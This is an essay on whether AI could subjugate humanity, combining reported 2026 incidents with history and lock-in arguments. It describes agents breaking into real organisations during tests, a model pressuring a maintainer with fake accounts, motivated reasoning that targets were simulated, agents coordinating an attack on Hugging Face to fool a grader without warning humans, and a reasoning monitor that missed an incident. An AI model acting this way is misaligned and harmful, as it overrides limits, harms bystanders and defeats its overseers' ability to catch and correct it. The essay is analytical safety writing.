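In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and investigators could read much of what the agents wrote as they worked. None of the agents was trying to rule anybody, but the incidents are more direct evidence of what AI might do than the history of the conquistadors, because they involve actual AI systems. To subjugate people, such systems would need the ability to defeat them, a willingness to act against their wishes, a way for many copies to work together, and the means to hold power afterwards.

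### Capability

METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a central estimate of 1.9 times.

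*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, that the information could help other developers go faster. Well-specified tasks also have clear right answers, unlike a task such as persuading a general to change sides.

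Doubling the pace falls far short of the runaway improvement that I. J. Good imagined. But Kokotajlo argues that AI might be able to take over with only a modest lead in skills such as hacking and persuasion.

### Willingness to act against people's wishes

An autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic (2026) treats the episode as a real-world warning sign. The attack fell far short of subjugation, but in Pettit's terms, the agent tried to penalize the maintainer's choice.

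Anthropic's own models went further in four incidents that the company disclosed between July and September 2026. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
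| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 systems installed it | Kept writing that its surroundings were simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, later realised it wasn't, and stopped |
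| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had been unable to abort its task |

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. By September it had changed its view and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

One of its experiments shows why. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret this evidence fairly well, but interpreted it poorly when it had a task to finish. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and names recklessness as the second fault.

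The internal research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same incident.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. If Anthropic is right, these models were dangerous because they disregarded safety rules to complete an assigned task, and they had no ambition to govern.

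In July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs.

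AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 had simply made a mistake about who the maintainer was. Agents on long jobs periodically summarise their work, because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

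The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system made up the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. They ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

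Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the five showed little or no gap between what they said and what they did.

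Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

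They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would attempt a full attack on an uninvolved third party.

| Model | Attempted the full attack | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
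| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |

The low figures for the newer Claude models may be good news, but these models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They suspected that someone was testing their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful with real targets than it was in the test, because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

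The way the tests were set up explains some of this conduct. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled it. AISI had deliberately left the internet on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Cyber Daily adds that AISI had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers had also assumed that they didn't need to tell a model with alignment training not to manipulate people.

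An impossible task explains why a model would look for unusual ways to complete it, but not why Mythos 5 continued even though it had written in its notes that the target was a real bystander. Managers also set impossible goals by accident, and they rely on employees to tell them when a goal can't be met.

Training may be part of the explanation. It rewards answers that score well, so a model might learn to aim for a high score instead of what its users want. This is hard to detect because the answers that score well are usually the ones users want. For example, a model might start writing code in a certain style after it is told that its grader likes that style. It may be aiming for a higher score, or it may have inferred that the user would like that style too.

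*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model follows its grader or its users and developers when their wishes conflict. The researchers train the model on invented documents that describe such a conflict, then observe which side it follows. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones did.

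This result weakens the argument that machines are safe because they lack a primate's drive to dominate. A system that aims only for a high score can still harm anyone who might keep it from getting one. But it would have little reason to govern a country unless doing so protected its score.

### Coordination among many copies

The clearest case of agents working together also began with agents trying to score well on a test. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tests. Each agent had its own task and was not allowed to contact the others. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were probably impossible to solve in the permitted way. An agent stuck on one of these tasks discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for ideas.

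*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attacking agents got into its production servers and read private databases.

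The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool a grader. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tests, but a research paper about the tests led them to conclude that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the answers.

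The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and investigators found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents set up mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. After one accidentally posted under another's name, they added digital signatures. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

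The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. One announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others complained that somebody had overwritten their work.

Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. Some experiments would almost certainly make the agent that ran them fail its task, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left or a spoiled record. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, because ending its run early would mean giving up its chance of passing. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

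More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and thought the results would be useful. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on the investigators' data, quotes three agents that considered warning a human and reports that investigators found none that tried.

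Amodei has called the group a "fanatically devoted collective". That description fits the volunteers but is a little too strong for the whole group. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it, calculated that it might spoil its own result, and backed out minutes before finishing. Another agent tried to delay its sacrifice by two hours and gave in only under pressure.

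There are innocent explanations here too. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype never intended for release. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, so the agents may have treated each other's requests as legitimate instructions. That seems plausible but only partly reassuring, because customers want agents that work in teams and companies will keep training them to do so.

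The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The other 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. The investigators found that its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view, and warned that it might have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

Copies of Mythos 5 showed a weaker form of the same behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in one of AISI's July runs deliberately left its account details in a public place for other agents doing the same test, and later added instructions on how to coordinate.

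These cases weaken the argument that AI systems would be too divided to act together, at least when they come from the same company and have the same goal.

### The ability to hold power

The Hugging Face attack collapsed within about a day of its peak. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of the remaining agents found that a service had stopped responding, guessed that it was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.

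Although the group was organised, it had no defence against someone ending its runs. But new agents took up the same behaviour after earlier ones had ended. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents created another two days later without knowing about the first. After the attack, a later wave of agents found the abandoned board and began using its system of signatures. They could do this only because OpenAI kept launching agents.

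In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried about a swarm that would be harder to switch off. He wrote in September that a swarm with a similar level of misalignment but greater capability might, in 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI became more powerful.

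Amodei presents this as a worry and gives no calculation for the 6 to 12 months. METR's estimate makes that period seem somewhat longer, because at twice the old pace, 6 to 12 months would bring as much progress as one to two years used to. The forecast also assumes that developers won't fix the misalignment in the meantime, though Amodei wants them to. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce them. He proposes that AI companies first give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies then agree on common limits, and that democracies finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

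Even if his forecast came true, control of the internet would not amount to rule over people. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and security firms were still finding it on hundreds of thousands about a decade later, but its makers never governed anyone. Hijacked computers can still give their controller some power. In 2021 criminals locked the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline and paid them about $4.4 million. If a botnet could do the same to thousands of companies at once, its controller could make many people obey for a while.

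To make that obedience last, an AI system would need several things that people still control:

- **Chips.** The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only one Dutch company makes. A system that seized every data centre would have a large stock of chips but no way to replace them as they failed, unless thousands of specialists kept working.
- **Energy.** Power stations need fuel, spare parts and repair crews, and grid operators can disconnect a data centre.
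- **Physical force.** A program can lock a door or disable an alarm, but it can't stop a determined group of people from cutting a cable unless other people or robots guard it.

A system might not need to own any of this if it could frighten or pay the people who do. It would still depend on their continued cooperation, as Hume's sultan depended on his mamluks. The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to pass a test that would be over within days, and none of them tried to secure chips, power or guards for the long term.

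People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can cut the power. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents involving its own models. Its new live monitors reliably stopped the behaviour in tests. But a monitor that reviews models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

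METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

AISI's results suggest how a low risk could grow as models become more capable. Mythos 5 mostly held back when it met practical obstacles, and a more capable model with the same tendencies would meet fewer of them. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempts at the full attack rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

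The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, which suggests that conduct need not get worse as capability grows. To rely on that, their makers would have to show that the models behave just as well when they don't suspect they are being tested, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to show this.

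## Whether AI rule would be the first of its kind, and whether it could be ended

People have escaped many rulers, including some who looked unbeatable. Whether they could escape an AI would depend partly on how closely it resembled those rulers. Writers who call AI unprecedented mean several things by the word.

### What is supposed to be new

In September 2023 Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). He contrasted it with the atom bomb, which a human decided to drop on Hiroshima. By 2026 he no longer called AI a tool. He said in an interview (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*) that you have full control over a tool such as a knife, whereas an agent makes decisions. He added that AI also invents things, such as the new way of playing Go that Google's AlphaGo used to beat a champion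 in 2016.

The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that Harari told a London audience in October that we have seen nothing like AI before, because "AIs are agents, not tools". He also said that, for the first time, something can understand and generate language better than we can. In his Davos talk, transcribed by the website TubeScript, he said language matters because humans took over the world by using words to get millions of strangers to cooperate, and until a few years ago nothing else on Earth could use words.

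Edoardo Campanella, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2024 that "for the first time, we will be dealing with a second highly intelligent species". He argued that this would end the intellectual monopoly that has kept humans supreme for thousands of years. He expected this to happen when AI departs from the human patterns it learned from and starts to build its own culture.

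Neither man denies that people have often subjugated one another. They are saying that the other party would be new.

Harari's 2023 version is the weakest. Aristotle called a slave a living tool, and the Roman writer Varro listed slaves with oxen and carts as farm equipment, set apart by their ability to talk. Slaves made decisions all the time, and sometimes they revolted. His claim works better for things that people manufacture, though a state or a company is arguably an agent built out of people. Campanella's claim is true of recorded history but not of our species' whole past, since *Homo sapiens* once shared Europe with the Neanderthals. The claim about language is harder to fault, because although Neanderthals may have talked, no earlier machine could hold a conversation as well as a person.

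### One of a kind or one of many

Whether an event is the first of its kind depends on how narrowly one describes it. The fall of Constantinople in 1453 was the only time a 21-year-old sultan captured that city, but it was also one of hundreds of times that an army with cannon took a walled town.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it makes it hard to forecast from past cases. In a hypothetical example from the nineteenth-century English logician John Venn, nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, but nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both groups, so he can't decide from the figures alone whether to go.

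A forecaster can reach almost any answer about AI rule by choosing which group of past cases to compare it with. Compared with other new technologies, AI looks safe, because people have introduced thousands of technologies and none has governed them. Compared with meetings between a stronger society and a weaker one, it looks alarming. A comparison with armed servants and their masters gives no clear answer, since the mamluks took the throne of Egypt but the janissaries never took the Ottoman one.

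Asking which features of past rule made it possible to end is more useful than asking whether AI rule would be the first of its kind. A ruler made of silicon would be a first, but the silicon alone would not make it harder to overthrow. A ruler that never needed anyone's work could be harder to overthrow. The table compares five cases on features that might affect how rule ends.

| | A different kind of mind | Made by the ruled | Needs their labour | Covers all humanity | Rulers age, die and quarrel |
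|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish rule in Mexico | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atlantic slavery | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mamluk Egypt | No | Trained by the dynasty they overthrew | Yes | No | Yes |
| East India Company in India | Only if a company has a mind | No, British merchants made it | Yes | No | The people running it did |
| Prospective AI rule | Yes | By a few of them | At first, later perhaps not | Perhaps | No ageing, but perhaps quarrels |

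Two of the differences are already certain: AI systems are a different kind of mind, at least in that they run on chips and can copy themselves exactly, and people are making them. Most people have little say in how they are made, just as Egyptian villagers had little say in which boys the sultan bought to train as soldiers. Still, being able to test and change a future ruler is an advantage that no conquered people has had.

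The claim that AI would not need human labour is a forecast. Today's systems depend on people to make chips, supply electricity and carry out repairs, and will until robots can do that work.

The claim that AI rule would cover everyone is also a forecast. The British Empire, the largest in history, governed about a quarter of the world's people at its height. Subjects of every past ruler could hope to flee abroad or get weapons from a foreign power. If an AI controlled only one country, its subjects could hope for the same.

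Software almost certainly doesn't age, since anyone with a good copy can restore it. However, companies now replace their leading models within months. No one knows whether AI rulers would quarrel with one another. Copies of one model have worked together in tests, but that is weak evidence about how systems built by rival companies would behave.

An AI ruler would therefore be the first of its kind, but its rule would be harder to end than any before it only if some of the forecasts came true.

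### How slaves became free

Between the early sixteenth century and the 1860s, ships left Africa with about 12.5 million enslaved Africans bound across the Atlantic, and nearly two million of them died on the way. The captives revolted on roughly one voyage in ten. In the Americas, many ran away, and some founded free communities in mountains and forests. Hundreds of uprisings failed, and only one destroyed slavery in a whole colony and founded a lasting state.

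That colony was French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. In 1789 it had nearly half a million slaves, who outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one, and it supplied about two-fifths of Europe's sugar. The French Revolution set the colonists against each other and against free people of colour. In August 1791 slaves in the north rose up and burned hundreds of plantations.

Spain and Britain then tried to seize the colony. French officials, who badly needed soldiers, proclaimed the slaves free in 1793, and the government in Paris confirmed their freedom the next year. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had been fighting for Spain, changed sides and helped drive the invaders out. By 1801 he governed the whole island.

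Napoleon sent a large army to retake the colony in 1802. Several of Louverture's generals joined the French, who then captured Louverture by a trick. But when news arrived that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, those generals changed sides again. Yellow fever killed much of the French army, including its commander, and a new war with Britain cut off reinforcements. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

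Humans fighting an AI would lack much of what helped the Haitians. The Haitians far outnumbered their masters, whereas an AI with enough chips could run more copies of itself than there are humans. They were also helped by yellow fever, which killed many French soldiers but couldn't infect an AI. A software flaw might weaken an AI in a similar way, though, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and an attack that disabled one might disable them all.

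During the quarrel among the rulers, France offered freedom because it needed Black soldiers. AI systems might also fight each other, which seems the most promising parallel, but they would have a reason to bid for human support only if humans could still affect who won.

British slavery ended differently. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 after twenty years of petitions and boycotts. At Christmas 1831 up to 60,000 slaves in Jamaica rebelled, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. Many British voters were horrified, and a reform of Parliament in 1832 weakened the planters' influence there. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid the slaves nothing and the owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending.

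Historians disagree about why Britain banned the slave trade. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that slavery had become less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave colonies were still thriving at the time of the ban, so the moral campaign must have mattered a great deal. If Drescher is right, a society can give up a profitable form of domination because enough of its members come to find it shameful.

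People might be able to shame an AI into freeing them, because AI systems learn from human writing, which includes many arguments against slavery. If Amodei is right that these systems pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, some of them might take our side. But nobody would have power over an AI that ruled the world, so people could only plead with the AI itself. British abolitionists could petition Parliament, which had power over the planters. Even then, Britain had been in the slave trade for well over two centuries before it abolished the trade.

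### How empires withdrew

In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived under colonial rule. Fewer than two million do now, and no other form of subjugation on that scale has ended so fast.

The Second World War left Britain deep in debt, and both the United States and the Soviet Union disliked the old European empires. Nationalist movements made the colonies steadily more expensive to hold. Britain also lost confidence in the Indians who had enforced its rule. In February 1946 about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British officials began to doubt that the rest of the armed forces would obey orders to suppress a mass uprising. Britain left India in August 1947.

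Portugal kept its African colonies much longer. By the early 1970s it was fighting wars in three of them, and its own officers were tired of the fighting. In April 1974 they overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, and all five colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

Withdrawal made sense for rulers who could go home, because they lost money and prestige but kept their own countries. An AI that governed the whole Earth would have nowhere else to go, so it would have less reason to give up power. People could still use sabotage, for example, to make ruling them more trouble than it was worth, but that would be risky because a ruler that no longer profits from its subjects may prefer to get rid of them. Cheap robot police would also make it less expensive for the AI to stay in power.

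### Soldiers who stop obeying

The best-known statistics on how people resist governments come from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or break away from a state. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

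Stephan and Chenoweth also looked at whether security forces changed sides, counting only large breakdowns in obedience, not individual desertions. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, such a breakdown more than quadrupled the chances of success. It happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolence to make soldiers more likely to defect, but they found no statistically significant effect.

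By these figures, nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a breakdown in the security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians may change sides instead, as they did in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

The headline comparison now looks somewhat weaker. Stephan and Chenoweth worried that their data favoured success, because peaceful movements that the police crush in the first week go unrecorded. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent movements threw stones and burned police stations. They found that this unarmed violence was associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data left out many campaigns and exaggerated the advantage of nonviolence. In the same year, Chenoweth reported that only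 about a third of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, though violent ones had done even worse.

These disputes are mostly about which tactics work best, and much less about whether a regime is in serious trouble when the people who carry out its orders stop doing so. In February 1986 the defence minister of the Philippines and a senior general turned against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos and took refuge in two army camps in Manila. Huge crowds surrounded the camps to protect them. Marines with tanks would not drive through the crowds, and a helicopter squadron ordered to attack landed inside one of the camps and joined the rebels. Marcos left the country the next day.

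If AI systems had flown those helicopters, the crowds would have needed the systems to disobey orders. Developers might train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might then refuse them from another AI too. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face are a discouraging example, because they recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

Stephan and Chenoweth write that resisters may have less influence over opponents who differ a lot from them in language, culture or religion. The marines in Manila were mostly Catholic Filipinos, like the nuns who knelt in front of their tanks. An AI system could recite the same prayers, but nobody can say whether an appeal like the nuns' would affect what it did.

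This route would be just as hard to use against a human dictator with machine soldiers.

### Could a ruler last for ever?

In a summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell within thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards markets after Mao. Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had simply been lucky.

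Caplan thought the survival of a totalitarian state depends mainly on succession. The state lasts if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. But a state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they see there tends to weaken their belief in the system. He therefore feared any technology that helped to solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government. AI might bring both, because it could rule without ever needing a successor and could be strong enough to govern everyone.

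North Korea suggests that a totalitarian state can survive a change of leader without AI. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice since 1948, and it still rules. But ageing may matter less than Caplan thought, because most dictators lose power in some other way first. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged.

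Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed argument that AI could make a form of rule permanent. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They then imagine an institution that has unchallenged military and economic power and wants to preserve some goal, which might be a religion, a dictator's wishes or democracy itself. They go through the reasons why states have fallen in the past:

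- Foreigners invaded or set a tempting example. A world government would have no foreigners to worry about.
- Leaders grew old and died. AI systems would do neither.
- New technology spread new values, as printing helped to spread Protestantism. A dominant institution could keep its lead through such changes, or simply stop inventing things.
- Soldiers and officials rebelled or stood aside. Loyal AI systems could replace them.

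People have passed on their wishes in writing for thousands of years, but we can't ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new moral problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal as a whole mind, human or artificial, which the institution could start up and consult whenever a hard case arose.

Keeping an exact copy is fairly easy. Suppose a computer stores a digit, either 0 or 1, that has a 1% chance of flipping each year. If the institution keeps several copies and resets them all to the majority value once a year, it will lose the digit only if most copies flip in the same year.

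| Copies | Chance of losing the digit in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | about 1 in 2 billion |

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so they need to be far enough apart that one fire or earthquake can't destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably survive for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

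It would be very hard for a regime to last that long. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. If four dangers each contribute a quarter of that 1% and AI removes three of them, the regime has an even chance of surviving for about 277 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below one in a million. The argument for permanent rule therefore works only if AI removes practically every cause of collapse, including any that nobody has thought of.

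But subjugation can be terrible without lasting a million years. A regime that lasted 277 years would outlive everyone it first subjugated, and their grandchildren. Atlantic slavery lasted about that long in many places.

### What might still bring it down

An AI ruler's goals might change even if it can be copied perfectly, because it would have to keep learning about the world, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that learning might change what it wants. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so a new experience can shift them, and the values of AI systems may be similar. To prevent this, the ruling institution could restart its AI systems often from an old version, have many copies judge each hard case separately, or use less experienced copies to check on the more experienced ones. As a last resort, it could ban philosophy and stop all progress. Finnveden and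 colleagues think some combination of these measures would more likely than not work, but they are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument.

They also assume that the institution knows how to build AI that reliably shares its goals, and they explicitly leave aside what would happen after a misaligned AI took over. This makes their argument much stronger for a human dictator with loyal AI than for an AI that had escaped its makers. Such an AI would probably have escaped because nobody knew how to give AI systems the right goals, and it might face the same problem when building a more capable successor. It could avoid this by never building one, but only if no rival might overtake it.

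Drift in a ruler's goals could help or harm people. The ruler may become kinder, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin, or it may lose any interest it had in keeping people alive.

Rival AIs are the more obvious threat to permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution is dominant, but it isn't clear how that would come about. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that the first country to build superintelligent AI could establish a world order no one could challenge, but add that such a country might not stay stable internally. Several AI systems of similar strength might watch one another as closely as they watched us. People might then be able to choose which AI ruled them, or they might be caught in a war between AIs. Both happened under human rulers in Saint-Domingue, where people gained their freedom partly because three empires wanted their help.

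The argument is weakest on the supply chain, at least for the first years of AI rule. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do every job, so they don't address an AI that seized power earlier and still needed people to make its chips. Each of the most advanced chipmaking machines has more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. An AI ruler would have to keep those suppliers working or replace them all with robots, which would also need parts.

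People could try to end AI rule by refusing to work. A strike in the chip factories would work very slowly, because large cloud companies expect their servers to last about five or six years, and the strikers would go hungry within days. A strike at the power stations would work much faster, because data centres usually have backup generators but often only enough fuel to run them for a day or two. However, it would also cut off electricity to hospitals, water pumps and the strikers' own families.
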